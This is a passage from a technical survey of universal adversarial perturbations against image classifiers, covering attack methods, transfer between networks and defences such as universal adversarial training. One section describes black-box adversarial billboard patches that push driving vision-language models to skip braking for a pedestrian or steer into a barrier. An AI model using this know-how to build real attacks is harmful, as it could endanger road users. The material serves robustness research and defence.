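AT-UAP comes from Li, Yang and colleagues, in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbation by Adversarial Example*. Its objective gives each training image x_i its own small shift d_i:

$$\max_{\|v\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ \min_{\|d_i\|_2\le r}\ \ell(x_i+d_i+v).$$

The inner minimum looks for the shift that best protects the image's label, and the outer maximum looks for the pattern v that does most damage anyway. In practice the method repeats three steps 1,000 times, with a mini-batch of 32 images each time:

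1. Move each image in ten small steps towards a higher score for its correct label. Each step is a tenth of the radius r, so the image can't leave the permitted region.
2. Add v to the shifted images and compute the gradient of the loss.
3. Update v with Adam and clip it to the budget of 10.

For a small radius r, the lowest loss within distance r of an image is about ℓ − r‖∇ℓ‖₂, the loss minus the radius times the length of its gradient. Suppose one pattern has an average loss of 5 and an average gradient length of 3, and another has 4.5 and 1. The first pattern scores higher without shifts, but with r = 0.5 the scores become about 3.5 and 4, so the second scores higher.

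The loss depends only on the sum x + d + v, so adding v to the image has the same effect as adding it to the perturbation. The objective therefore favours perturbations whose loss stays high when v changes a little. Liu and colleagues used the same idea of flat maxima to explain the poor results of very large mini-batches, but here flatness is optimised directly.

The algorithm only approximates this objective. The inner steps, as the paper defines them, don't use v and only make the network more confident about the clean picture. The resulting shift may not be the one that best counteracts v.

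The shifts are also small, with a radius of 4 in the 2-norm for real photographs. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, as stated in the paper, that is a typical change of 0.01 per value, which could hardly matter. The step size of 0.005 makes more sense if values run from 0 to 1, in which case the typical change is about 2.6 on the 0 to 255 scale. Even then, a shifted image moves by only 2 percent of the average image's norm, and unseen photographs lie much further away. The shifts therefore can't replace new pictures, and at most they stop v from depending on fine details of the old ones.

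### What the shifts add

Li and colleagues tested whether the direction of the shift matters by replacing the shift with random Gaussian noise of the same 2-norm. They ran the test with real photographs and, separately, with only a plain grey image plus a little noise. With the grey image, the inner steps push it towards a randomly chosen label, within a radius that grows to 20. Each figure below is the average fooling rate of five perturbations, each tested on the network it was computed on (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 or ResNet-152).

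| Starting point | Random noise | Adversarial shifts | Adversarial shifts and consistency term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 93.1% | 94.4% | 94.9% |
| Grey image | 31.8% | 86.7% | 88.0% |

Adversarial shifts improve on noise by little more than a point when there are plenty of photographs, but they add 55 points when there are none. This is presumably because pushing a grey image towards many different labels adds variety that noise lacks. Altered images seem to help most when real ones are scarce, but the paper has no results for a few dozen or a few hundred photographs.

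The consistency term in the last column is ln(sin²θ), where θ is the angle between the network's scores for two different images. Training v to lower this term makes the network respond more alike to different images. The average correlation between the scores for the perturbation alone and those for perturbed photographs also rises, from 0.67 with unaltered training images to 0.73 with shifts and 0.78 with both changes. This fits the view that a universal perturbation acts as a strong feature that overrides the picture.

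### Changing the network as well

Zhang and colleagues, whose 2025 paper also contains the reruns of SPGD and SGA, add a search over the network's weights θ. For a mini-batch of B images, the objective of DM-UAP is

$$\max_{\|v\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \min_{\|\theta'-\theta\|\le\rho}\ \frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\ \min_{\|x_i'-x_i\|\le r}\ \ell(x_i'+v;\theta').$$

All the images in the mini-batch share one altered network θ′, but each has its own altered version x′. The method works as follows:

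1. Draw a mini-batch of 125 training images.
2. Adjust the weights to lower the loss, staying within a distance ρ of the original weights.
3. Keep the adjusted weights and alter the images, each within a distance r of the original, to lower the loss further.
4. Update v to raise the loss on the altered images and network, and return it to the budget.
5. Continue with the next mini-batch, and widen both radii as the passes go on.

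Widening the radii gradually is a form of curriculum learning, which starts with easy cases and moves to harder ones. If both radii were large from the start, training would begin with the hardest cases, while v was still close to zero.

The reason for changing the network is that v is trained using the gradients of one set of weights. Some of its effect may depend on the exact values of those weights and would disappear if they were adjusted slightly. A perturbation that still works after the adjustment should depend less on those exact values. This argument applies most directly to attacks on other networks, and less directly to new images on the same network, because the network processes those images with its original weights.

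The experiments used the same training sets, budget and validation images as the reruns of SPGD and SGA. With 500 training images, DM-UAP's fooling rate was on average 12.1 points higher than SGA's. For perturbations computed on ResNet-152, the average fooling rate over five networks was 69.56 percent with 500 images and 73.42 percent with 10,000, so twenty times as many images added less than four points. That average mostly reflects networks the perturbation was not computed on, so the gain on ResNet-152 itself could be larger.

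Zhang and colleagues also tested the order of the two inner steps and the size of the radii. The order can matter because the second search depends on the result of the first. The published version changes the network first, then adjusts the images to the changed network. Setting the radii to zero gives the ordinary average loss again, but a very large ρ would allow a network that no longer behaves like the one under attack.

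DM-UAP took 2 hours 21 minutes, compared with 28 minutes for SPGD.

### Better generalisation, more computation or a better optimiser?

AT-UAP and DM-UAP both beat SPGD with small sets, but each comparison changes more than the images or the network. AT-UAP also uses Adam instead of sign steps, and its loss is the raw score of the correct label instead of cross-entropy. DM-UAP also takes five times as long as SPGD.

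With thousands of images, AT-UAP's lead comes entirely from its update rule. The next table shows averages over the same five networks, again with each perturbation tested on the network used to train it.

| Attack | Alters images or weights | Average fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| SPGD | no | 92.8% |
| Adam, raw score as loss, random noise | only by noise | 93.1% |
| AT-UAP | images | 94.9% |
| SPGD with momentum | no | 95.2% |
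| SGA with momentum | no | 95.9% |
| DM-UAP | images and weights | 95.9% |

SPGD with momentum, which Liu and colleagues ran on unaltered images, does slightly better than AT-UAP, and DM-UAP only ties with the momentum version of SGA. Altering the images or weights therefore brings no visible advantage here, though the rows come from three papers with different training sets and settings, so gaps of a point or less mean little.

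Extra computation doesn't explain these figures well. AT-UAP computes about 352,000 single-image gradients, 320,000 of them in the inner steps. The version with random noise skips the inner steps and computes only 32,000, yet it performs about as well as SPGD does with 200,000.

In a control with 500 images, Zhang and colleagues found that adding momentum alone raised SPGD's fooling rate from 37.22 to 54.34 percent. DM-UAP reached 70.14 percent, so a better update rule on unaltered images accounts for about half of DM-UAP's gain over SPGD. The other 16 points could come from the altered images and weights, or from the additional gradients that DM-UAP computes on them.

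Altering the images and weights helped a lot with 500 training images and little with 10,000, as we would expect if the alterations prevent overfitting. But SPGD's runs on the small set may also have stopped too early, after only 80 updates. In that case, a method that makes more progress per update would show the same pattern without generalising any better.

The AT-UAP baseline has a related problem. The original AT-UAP makes 1,000 updates regardless of how many images it has. If the 2025 rerun kept that schedule, AT-UAP made more than twelve times as many updates as SPGD on the 500-image set, which might explain much of its large lead on ResNet-152.

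Running SPGD with momentum for as long as DM-UAP would settle part of the question. Five times as many passes over 500 images would make 400 updates. Even SGA, which takes about three times as long as SPGD, used less computation than DM-UAP. Another control would apply Li and colleagues' noise test to the weights, changing them at random within the same radius. If random changes worked as well, the search for the hardest network would be unnecessary.

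Comparing fooling rates on the 500 training images with those on unseen images would show most directly whether SPGD or DM-UAP reduces overfitting, but neither paper makes this comparison.

### Rotations, crops and flips

In plain augmentation, the attacker rotates, crops or mirrors the training images at random. This needs no extra gradients, so it takes much less computation than searching for the hardest version of each image.

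Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*, blamed overfitting for the poor results of earlier attacks with few images, and used augmentation to counter it. They rotated images by about 5 degrees, cropped them at random and flipped them horizontally or vertically. These changes often made the main object unrecognisable, so its original label could be wrong. Their loss avoids this problem by using no labels. Training lowers the cosine similarity between the network's scores for the augmented image with and without v.

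| Attack | Training images | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular vectors (Khrulkov and Oseledets) | 64 | 52.0% | 60.0% | 44.0% |
| Cosine loss with augmentation | 32 | 93.5% | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| Cosine loss with augmentation | 64 | 96.0% | 94.9% | 91.8% |
| Cosine loss, full ImageNet training set | over a million | 97.4% | 96.4% | not reported |

The attack loses only about 1.5 points on the two VGG networks when trained on 64 images instead of the full training set. With 32 images, it does better than SGA did with 500.

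These are the best results with a few dozen photographs among the attacks covered here, but they don't show how much augmentation contributed, because the main comparison doesn't include a run on the same images without it. The attack also uses a different loss from the others, and its standard 1,000 updates are many more than SPGD makes with 500 images. A long run with a good loss might do nearly as well on unaltered images.

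A simple calculation shows what augmentation would have to achieve. Suppose the sampling errors of gradients from two versions of the same photograph have a correlation of c. With n versions of each of m photographs, the variance of the average gradient is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left(c+\frac{1-c}{n}\right),$$

where σ² is the variance for a single version. However many versions the attacker makes, m photographs can't be worth more than m/c. At c = 0.5, augmentation at best doubles the set. For 32 photographs to do the work of 500, c would have to be below 0.064. This may be less far-fetched than it sounds, because v stays in place while a flip or crop moves every detail of the picture to other pixels. Nobody seems to have measured the correlation.

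In another experiment in the 2021 paper, Zhang, Benz and colleagues trained perturbations for VGG-16 on images from a single class and found that they performed only marginally worse than perturbations trained on all classes. This experiment tests class coverage directly, which the work of Park and colleagues could not do, and suggests that the training set does not need one image per class. Changing the training class changed the wrong label that most perturbed images received.

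Lee, Song and Son (2025) tested augmentation without training photographs in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*. They added noise to the current perturbation, cut out random regions, enlarged them and used them as training images. The network assigned different regions to different classes, such as brain coral or a hockey puck. Rotating, rescaling or shuffling these regions raised the average fooling rate over five networks. Applying the same changes to plain noise lowered the rate, so augmentation seems to need images with some content.

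Lee and colleagues also found that the changes helped less on the network used for training than on others. Their perturbation trained on ResNet-152 fooled that network on 85.65 percent of pictures, while SGA with momentum and 10,000 photographs reached 94.04 percent. Averaged over five networks, however, their perturbation reached 79.28 percent, compared with 74.09 percent for SGA and 73.42 percent for DM-UAP. They chose their settings using ImageNet training images, so the attack was not entirely independent of real data.

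### Work since DM-UAP

No direct successor to DM-UAP appears to have been published by late 2026, but newer attacks on other kinds of model use related ideas. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) attacks networks that analyse microscope images of tissue. One version of its attack switches at random to another network every eight steps, rather than adjusting one network's weights. It chooses from a pool made up of some or all of seven networks. A small pool gives the strongest attack on a specific network, while a large pool gives a broader attack on many.

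*Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026), which concerns systems that detect intrusions into computer networks, compares its method with others twice, once with the same step size for all and once with a step size tuned for each. Its method stayed ahead both times, so a lucky choice of step size is unlikely to explain the result. A similar control would be useful for image attacks. For DM-UAP, it would involve tuning the step size and the number of passes for SPGD with momentum on the same 500 images.

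## Do the perturbations work on other kinds of images and on other models?

Most of the fooling rates so far were measured on new ImageNet images, using the same network the perturbation was trained on. An attacker may have to train on images from a different source, or may not know which network will classify the perturbed images. Perturbations often still work in either case, although the sampling theorems cover neither.

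Those theorems compare a batch with the distribution it came from. Suppose the attacker draws the batch from a source ν, such as holiday photographs, but the images under attack come from another source μ. For any pattern v,

$$F_\mu(v)-F_b(v)=\big[F_\nu(v)-F_b(v)\big]+\big[F_\mu(v)-F_\nu(v)\big].$$

The first bracket is the sampling error, which tends to shrink as the attacker collects more images from ν. The second is the difference between the two sources, which a larger batch doesn't remove. Moving to another network changes the loss ℓ, which adds another difference of the same kind.

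### Photographs from another source

In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues trained perturbations on ImageNet and on three substitute datasets: COCO and Pascal VOC, which are used for object detection, and Places365, which contains scenes such as kitchens and beaches. They aimed each perturbation at one wrong label. The loss raises that label's score until it leads every other class by a set margin, so training doesn't require the photographs' true labels. The table gives results on ImageNet images, averaged over five networks and eight target labels.

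| Training photographs | Fooling rate | Images given the target label |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 86.5% | 64.3% |
| COCO | 86.1% | 63.3% |
| Pascal VOC | 85.5% | 62.9% |
| Places365 | 85.6% | 60.6% |

Changing the source of the training images lowers the fooling rate by about one point. The lower target rate for Places365 comes partly from a single failure. With the "fig" pattern trained on Places365, VGG-19 classified 24.3 percent of images as "fig", compared with 74.4 percent when the pattern was trained on ImageNet. The rates for the other seven targets stayed within seven points of their ImageNet values. The paper's supplement reports the same test on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. The average target rate over four networks was 68.8 percent with CIFAR-100's own images and between 68.6 and 69.2 percent with the substitutes.

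The same paper reports an untargeted attack trained on ImageNet that averages 92.9 percent, almost seven points above the targeted perturbations trained on COCO. Nearly all of that difference comes from targeting rather than from using substitute photographs, because targeted perturbations trained on ImageNet also reached only 86.5 percent.

The 2017 image-by-image algorithm depends much more on the training dataset. In results that Zhang and colleagues reprint in the supplement, it fooled GoogLeNet on 78.9 percent of images when trained on ImageNet, but on only 28.2 percent when trained on a substitute dataset. On AlexNet the rate fell from 93.3 to 73.1 percent. The algorithm pushes each training image across its nearest decision boundary, so its result may depend more on the particular images than a pattern built around the features of one class does.

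The substitutes also do badly when there are few of them. The next table gives results for VGG-16.

| Training images | Fooling rate, ImageNet | Fooling rate, Places365 | Target rate, ImageNet | Target rate, Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87.1% | 41.9% | 66.0% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 92.3% | 78.2% | 78.7% | 53.1% |
| 1,000 | 93.6% | 92.8% | 81.6% | 81.7% |
| All | 93.6% | 93.2% | 82.6% | 83.5% |

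The source of the training images makes a 45-point difference when there are only ten of them, but almost none when there are a thousand or more. Ten ImageNet images even worked better than a hundred from Places365, so the number of images an attacker needs depends on where they come from.

The 87 percent from ten photographs is also higher than SPGD's result on the same network with 500. This may be partly because the 2020 attack normally makes 1,000 updates whatever the size of the training set. However, the table seems to show one run per cell, and the result could depend heavily on which ten images were chosen.

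It is unclear why scene photographs are less useful in small numbers. An ImageNet picture usually shows one prominent object, which the pattern has to overpower, and a landscape may be easier to overpower. The supplement describes a photograph of a pineapple that kept its label under both a targeted and an untargeted perturbation, because the network responded more strongly to the pineapple than to the pattern. Training on such pictures could make a pattern stronger, though the paper doesn't test this.

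### Artificial images

In the 2020 experiments, perturbations trained on plain backgrounds did much worse than those trained on photographs. For VGG-19, a perturbation trained on white images fooled the network on 37.0 percent of pictures, and one trained on Gaussian noise fooled it on 33.5 percent. Almost none of the pictures received the target label, "sea lion". However, the network classified the white-image perturbation as "sea lion" when it was shown alone. The attack had found features of the target class without any photographs, but they were too weak to determine the label when added to a real picture.

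The 2021 attack by Zhang and colleagues lowers the cosine similarity between the network's scores with and without the perturbation. It uses better artificial images, called "jigsaw" images, which are locally smooth, like photographs, and vary at random between coarse and fine patterns.

A later attack uses such images to disturb the network's early layers. Liu, Feng and colleagues, in *TRM-UAP* (2023), split the outputs of each convolution layer into a positive part C⁺ and a negative part C⁻, then maximise

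$$\sum_{i\le l'}\log\|C_i^{+}\|_2-\alpha\sum_{i\le l''}\log\|C_i^{-}\|_2 ,$$

where l′ and l″ are the last layers included in each sum and α sets the weight of the second sum. ReLU units pass on only positive numbers. Shrinking the negative outputs moves those just below zero to just above it, and later updates can then enlarge them. The sums usually leave out the deeper layers, which respond to features more specific to certain classes. Training starts with simple artificial images and gradually makes them more complex.

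The next table compares these attacks with methods that had real ImageNet photographs. Each perturbation attacks the network it was computed on.

| Attack and training images | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine loss, flat images | 80.0% | 39.9% | 81.3% | 79.5% | 29.9% | 62.1% |
| Cosine loss, Gaussian noise | 89.5% | 48.7% | 76.1% | 75.4% | 49.9% | 67.9% |
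| Cosine loss, jigsaw images | 91.1% | 87.6% | 89.5% | 86.8% | 65.4% | 84.1% |
| TRM-UAP, artificial images | 93.5% | 85.3% | 94.3% | 91.4% | 67.5% | 86.4% |
| 2017 algorithm, photographs | 93.3% | 78.9% | 78.3% | 77.8% | 84.0% | 82.5% |
| Cosine loss, photographs | 96.5% | 90.5% | 97.4% | 96.4% | 90.2% | 94.2% |

Four of the rows use the same loss, so they show fairly directly what the images contribute. Flat images with no content give 62 percent, jigsaw images 84 percent and photographs 94 percent. Most of what the attacker needs is therefore in the network's weights, as the feature explanation implies.

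Photographs help far more on some networks than on others. They add three points to the jigsaw result on GoogLeNet but 25 on ResNet-152. SPGD's results also fell most on ResNet-152 when it had only 500 images.

Khrulkov and Oseledets found that a perturbation trained on 16 photographs fooled VGG-19 on 56 percent of images, and that larger batches added little. They inferred that the batch solution was close to the solution for the full dataset. But a perturbation trained on flat images, with a different loss, fools the same network on 79.5 percent of images, even though flat images don't represent ImageNet. A fooling rate that barely changes with batch size is therefore poor evidence that the batch represents ImageNet.

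The artificial-image results may be somewhat better than an attacker with no photographs could achieve. TRM-UAP checks the fooling rate on a substitute dataset at regular intervals to decide when to stop. It also uses different values of l′, l″ and α for each network, which would be hard to choose without photographs.

The 2021 paper also tested patterns that can be made without images or a network. Adding a plain checkerboard to each picture cut the average accuracy of eight networks to 25.3 percent, while uniform noise of the same size left it at 67.3 percent. The limit on the perturbations was a tenth of the pixel range, about 25 on the 0 to 255 scale, so these figures don't measure a checkerboard's effect at the usual limit of 10.

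### Images that resist, and images of another size

These perturbations were trained on various sources but tested on the kind of images their target networks were trained on. An attacker could also encounter unusual images, and some images resist universal perturbations much better than others.

Zhang and colleagues computed five perturbations for VGG-16 in separate runs and listed the validation images whose labels each one failed to change. One perturbation failed on 1,282 of the 50,000 images and another on 1,307, and 1,028 images were on both lists. If the failures were unrelated, the lists would share about 34 images. The same images also tend to resist perturbations computed for different networks. The perturbation for VGG-16 failed on 1,309 images and the one for ResNet-152 failed on 4,890. Both failed on 1,035 images, about eight times as many as expected by chance.

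The resistant pictures tend to contain many edges and repetitive patterns. A collection of photos of fabrics or brick walls would presumably have a lower fooling rate than ImageNet, even if the training batch represented ImageNet perfectly. The reported rates are averages over one mixture of easy and hard pictures.

Image size also affects how often a pattern fools a network. Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture, can process images of sizes they were not trained on. A pattern trained on jigsaw images of 224 by 224 pixels fooled VGG-16 on 89.5 percent of pictures at that size, but on 54.1 percent at 168 by 168 and 62.9 percent at 336 by 336. Randomly resizing the pattern during training raised the last two figures to 64.3 and 71.5 percent, but lowered the first by about three points.

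### The same images, another network

Attackers who don't know the target network can train a perturbation on a network they have and hope it also works on the target. Khrulkov and Oseledets tested this with the best perturbation for each of their three networks, all computed from the same 64 images.

| Network under attack | Perturbation from VGG-16 | Perturbation from VGG-19 | Perturbation from ResNet50 |
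|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 52% | 60% | 39% |
| VGG-19 | 48% | 60% | 38% |
| ResNet50 | 41% | 47% | 44% |

The VGG-19 perturbation fooled both other networks more often than their own perturbations did. This is possible because the method doesn't maximise the fooling rate directly, so a network's own perturbation isn't necessarily the most effective against it. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that different networks all learn to detect edges, so a pattern that resembles edges interferes with any of them. TRM-UAP focuses on early layers for a similar reason.

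A high fooling rate on a second network can also mean that the network is easy to disturb. In the 2020 supplement, the pattern trained for VGG-19 on Gaussian noise fooled VGG-19 on 33.5 percent of images and AlexNet on 76.1 percent. Since the pattern worked poorly on the network it was trained for, its higher rate on AlexNet is unlikely to have come from matching that network's specific weaknesses. Testing a random pattern of the same size on each network would control for this, but the usual transfer tables don't include that test.

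### Do more training images help transfer?

In a 2025 comparison, Zhang and colleagues computed perturbations on five networks with 500 and with 10,000 images, and tested each perturbation on all five. To show whether extra images help as much on other networks as on the source, the network used for training, the table separates results on the source from results on the other four. Both are averaged over the five sources.

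| Attack | Source, 500 | Source, 10,000 | Gain | Other four, 500 | Other four, 10,000 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 algorithm | 27.1% | 69.4% | 42.3 | 19.8% | 39.8% | 20.0 |
| SPGD | 60.4% | 91.7% | 31.3 | 32.2% | 56.1% | 23.9 |
| SGA | 77.9% | 94.5% | 16.6 | 47.8% | 61.2% | 13.4 |
| AT-UAP | 86.6% | 94.7% | 8.1 | 48.7% | 57.7% | 9.0 |
| DM-UAP | 92.3% | 95.9% | 3.6 | 59.4% | 64.3% | 4.9 |

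Extra training images raise the fooling rates of the three weaker attacks by more percentage points on the source network than on other networks. AT-UAP and DM-UAP, the attacks that alter the images or the model, gain slightly more on the other networks, but they have little room to improve on the source. In every row, the extra images remove a larger share of the failures (images the attack doesn't fool) on the source network. For SPGD, they remove 79 percent of failures on the source and 35 percent on other networks, and for DM-UAP, 47 and 12 percent.

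Training on more images therefore improves transfer, but most of the shortfall remains. Even with 10,000 training images, the best attack in the table fails on more than a third of images when tested on a different network. As before, some of the gain may come from the extra updates rather than the extra images.

Results for TRM-UAP, which trains without photographs, also suggest that photographs help less with transfer than with fooling the source network. Over the same five networks and with the same budget, its perturbations fool networks other than the source on an average of 60.0 percent of images, compared with 56.1 percent for SPGD with 10,000 photographs and 64.3 percent for DM-UAP. On the source network, SPGD and DM-UAP both clearly beat TRM-UAP's 86.4 percent. The figures come from two papers with different tuning, so differences of a few points could disappear in a direct test.

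Changing the training procedure can improve transfer to other models without new images. The random resizing in the 2021 paper lowered the fooling rate on VGG-16, the source model, but raised it from 49.0 to 57.0 percent on GoogLeNet and from 38.4 to 44.3 percent on ResNet-152. Perhaps a pattern that works at several sizes depends less on the exact filters of one network.

Adding a second network to the training gave mixed results. With 10,000 images, DM-UAP perturbations trained jointly on AlexNet and VGG-16 fooled GoogLeNet on 66.3 percent of pictures, against 57.2 percent for those trained on VGG-16 alone. The rate rose by only 1.5 points on ResNet-152 and fell by almost three on VGG-19, presumably because training on AlexNet as well makes the perturbation less specific to the VGG design.

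Perturbations transfer even less well between different kinds of network. Zhang and colleagues trained perturbations on four vision transformers and tested them on the five convolutional networks.

| Source network | SPGD | SGA | AT-UAP | DM-UAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 40.5% | 45.5% | 48.6% | 54.6% |
| ViT-L | 30.1% | 39.2% | 45.1% | 50.0% |
| DeiT-S | 30.9% | 42.9% | 49.1% | 53.1% |
| DeiT-B | 32.8% | 35.9% | 36.6% | 39.5% |

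DM-UAP averages 49 percent here, about 15 points less than between convolutional networks. Results also vary widely among the transformers. DeiT-B has the same basic layout as ViT-B and differs mainly in its training, yet its DM-UAP perturbation does 15 points worse. How a network was trained may matter as much for transfer as its design.

### Targeted perturbations

A perturbation trained on one network is much more likely to make another network give a wrong label than a particular chosen label. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues used COCO photographs to train five perturbations, each meant to make a different network label images "sea lion". Each perturbation produced that label for 50 to 83 percent of images on the network it was trained on. On the other networks, it changed 35 to 83 percent of labels, but produced "sea lion" for less than 2 percent of images, except between the two VGG networks.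 The VGG-19 perturbation produced "sea lion" for 44.5 percent of images on VGG-16, and the VGG-16 perturbation did so for 13.7 percent on VGG-19.

This limits how far a universal perturbation can be explained as a dominant feature of one class. The features in the pattern that make VGG-16 predict "sea lion" do not have that effect on ResNet-152, so the part of the effect that transfers seems to be a more general disturbance.

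Park and colleagues compared targeted universal perturbations with targeted perturbations made for single images. They computed both kinds on a ResNet-18 and tested them on a VGG-16 and on a second ResNet-18 with different initial weights. They counted only images that the perturbation had moved to the target label on the first network, so the universal perturbations' lower success there couldn't explain a lower transfer rate. The single-image perturbations transferred better for all ten target classes and on both test networks.

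A universal perturbation has to work on many images, but that doesn't mean it will work on many networks. Park and colleagues argue that different networks learn some of the same faint cues because those cues help to classify real photographs, and that a tailored perturbation can use more of these cues than a universal one can. This agrees with their other experiment, in which a new network learned much less about real images from universal perturbations than from tailored ones. Their comparison doesn't cover untargeted perturbations, which only have to cause the general disturbance.

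### Vision-language models

Vision-language models take images and text and answer in text. They usually contain a vision encoder, a network that turns the image into numbers for a language model to process. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) attacked three such models built to drive cars: Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. They write that most earlier attacks on multimodal models used single images in tasks such as captioning, whereas a driving model receives a continuous sequence of images.

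Their perturbations are patches on roadside advertisements in a driving simulator. In one scene, a patch on a bus shelter is meant to stop the model from braking for a pedestrian, and in the other, a patch on a billboard is meant to make it steer into a barrier. The attacker sees only the models' answers. At each step, the researchers pick 20 random directions, test the patch with a small change in each direction and its opposite, and use the 40 results to estimate how to improve it. They made one patch for each model and another optimised for all three together.

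They report a transfer rate, which is a patch's success rate on another model divided by its success rate on its own model. It averaged 0.815 at the crosswalk and 0.833 on the highway, with individual values between 0.73 and 0.91. At a transfer rate of 0.8, a patch that works in 85 percent of cases on its own model works in 68 percent on the other. In the part of the approach where the car must decide, patches produced the intended answer in 78.5 to 89.1 percent of video frames on their own model and in 64.7 to 79.4 percent on the others.

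Transfer was strongest between Dolphins and LeapVAD. Fernandez and colleagues attribute this to the models' vision encoders, which are based on CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. This is plausible, because an attack on a shared encoder would affect every later stage of processing. But the three models tested also differ in their language models and in how they combine pictures with text, so comparing only these three can't isolate the encoder's effect.

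These transfer rates look higher than those between ImageNet classifiers, but the attacks are very different. A patch covers only a small part of the view and may change its pixels by any amount, while the classifier perturbations cover the whole picture and change each pixel value by at most 10. The frames of one approach also resemble each other far more than ImageNet photographs do, so fooling a model on most of them is much easier than fooling one on 50,000 unrelated pictures. The closest equivalent for driving would be to train a patch on several streets and test it on others.

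## What does this mean for testing and defending a classifier?

Apart from sampling error, the fooling rate measured on images not used in training is a lower bound on the rate the best perturbation within the budget could achieve. A high rate shows that the classifier is vulnerable, but a low one may only mean that the attack was weak.

In the 2025 comparison by Zhang and colleagues, ResNet-152 looked fairly robust to a perturbation trained with SPGD on 500 images, but one trained with AT-UAP on the same number of images fooled it on 80 percent of pictures.

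In *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, Mummadi, Brox and Metzen instead measure robustness as the smallest budget at which one perturbation makes the network misclassify 75 percent of images. For an undefended ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, they found a budget of 14.9 on the 0 to 255 scale. This is an upper bound on the network's robustness, because a better attack might need a smaller budget. They find it by binary search, which moves to larger budgets whenever an attack fails, so one unlucky run can make a network look more robust than it is.

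To show that a classifier is safe, a tester needs a limit on the damage that any perturbation can do. Zeng and colleagues could prove such limits only for small networks.

### Fine-tuning on a pool of ten perturbations

An obvious defence is to train the network on perturbed images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried this in 2017 on VGG-F, which their perturbation had fooled on 93.7 percent of validation images:

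1. They computed ten universal perturbations for the network.
2. They trained it for five more passes over the training images. Each image had an even chance of receiving a perturbation, picked at random from the ten.
3. They computed a new perturbation for the fine-tuned network and measured its fooling rate.

The new perturbation still fooled the network on 76.2 percent of images. A second round of fine-tuning, with ten perturbations computed for the fine-tuned network, raised the rate to 80.0 percent, and further rounds generally did not bring it below 76.2 percent. The error rate on clean images rose slightly.

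This defender trains a network on a few patterns and wants it to resist all of them, much as an attacker trains a pattern on a few images and wants it to work on all of them. Many different patterns can fool a network, so it may learn to ignore ten of them and remain vulnerable to others. Mummadi and colleagues think such overfitting is the probable cause. Testing the original ten perturbations on the fine-tuned network would help check this, but the 2017 paper doesn't report that test. If they no longer worked, the network had overfitted to them, but if they still fooled it on most images, it had not learned to resist even the patterns it was trained on.

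Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took one precaution against overfitting. They kept each perturbation's direction fixed but scaled the perturbation for each image to the smallest size that changed the label.

When Mummadi and colleagues tested the 2017 defence on CIFAR-10, it gave a worse trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness than ordinary adversarial training, which computes a new perturbation for every image. It also took 3,118 seconds per pass over the data, compared with 189 for ordinary adversarial training.

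### Training the network and the perturbation together

Shafahi and colleagues replace the fixed pool with one perturbation that changes throughout training. Their method, universal adversarial training, looks for network weights w that minimise the damage from the worst universal perturbation:

$$\min_w\ \max_{\|v\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(x_i+v;\,w).$$

For fixed weights, the inner maximum is the full-dataset problem that an attacker faces. Solving it again after every change to the weights would take far too long, so the method keeps v from one mini-batch to the next:

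1. Draw a mini-batch and add the current v to its images.
2. Adjust the weights slightly to lower the average loss on these perturbed images.
3. Compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to v on the same mini-batch, and update v ← clip(v + ε·sign(g)).
4. Continue with the next mini-batch, keeping the new weights and the new v.

Each update, whether to the perturbation v or to the network, uses a mini-batch instead of the whole dataset, and the paper calls v "mini-batch universal". In step 2, the network trains against a v computed from earlier mini-batches, so v has to work on images other than the ones it was just fitted to.

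Training a classifier to resist a universal perturbation takes twice as long as ordinary training because each mini-batch needs a second gradient computation. A faster version computes both gradients in the same backward pass and updates the network weights w and the perturbation v simultaneously, so it takes almost no longer than ordinary training.

Shafahi and colleagues attacked each finished network with new universal perturbations. The budget was 8 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet.

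| Network and training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on perturbed images |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet on CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| WideResNet, adversarial training with tailored perturbations | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| WideResNet, universal adversarial training | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| WideResNet, low-cost version | 93.5% | 86.1% |
| AlexNet on ImageNet, ordinary | 56.4% | 3.9% |
| AlexNet, universal adversarial training | 49.5% | 42.0% |
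| AlexNet, low-cost version | 48.4% | 28.3% |

The defence lowers accuracy on clean images by less than two percentage points on CIFAR-10, but by seven for AlexNet. A defended ResNet-101 had 74.4 percent accuracy on perturbed ImageNet images, compared with 7.2 percent for an ordinary one, though the paper doesn't report the defended network's accuracy on clean images. The defence gives little protection against tailored attacks, which reduced the defended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 17.2 percent.

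### Does the perturbation keep up with the network?

The network's weights change with every mini-batch, but the perturbation v gets only one gradient step each time. Mummadi and colleagues therefore doubt that v can keep up. If it falls behind, the network trains against perturbations that no longer fool it.

The large step size helps because each step is as big as the whole budget, so a pixel value can go from one limit to the other in two updates. The SPGD attack, with steps of 1 and a budget of 10, needs 20 updates. But two noisy mini-batches can also reverse a value when many earlier ones pushed it the other way.

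Shafahi and colleagues plotted the network's accuracy just before and just after each update of the perturbation v. Accuracy dropped visibly when the update used the sign of the gradient, but not when it used the plain gradient. Networks trained with sign updates were also more robust. Shafahi and colleagues interpret the larger drop as evidence of a stronger adversary, but it could also mean that v had become less effective as the network trained, before the update.

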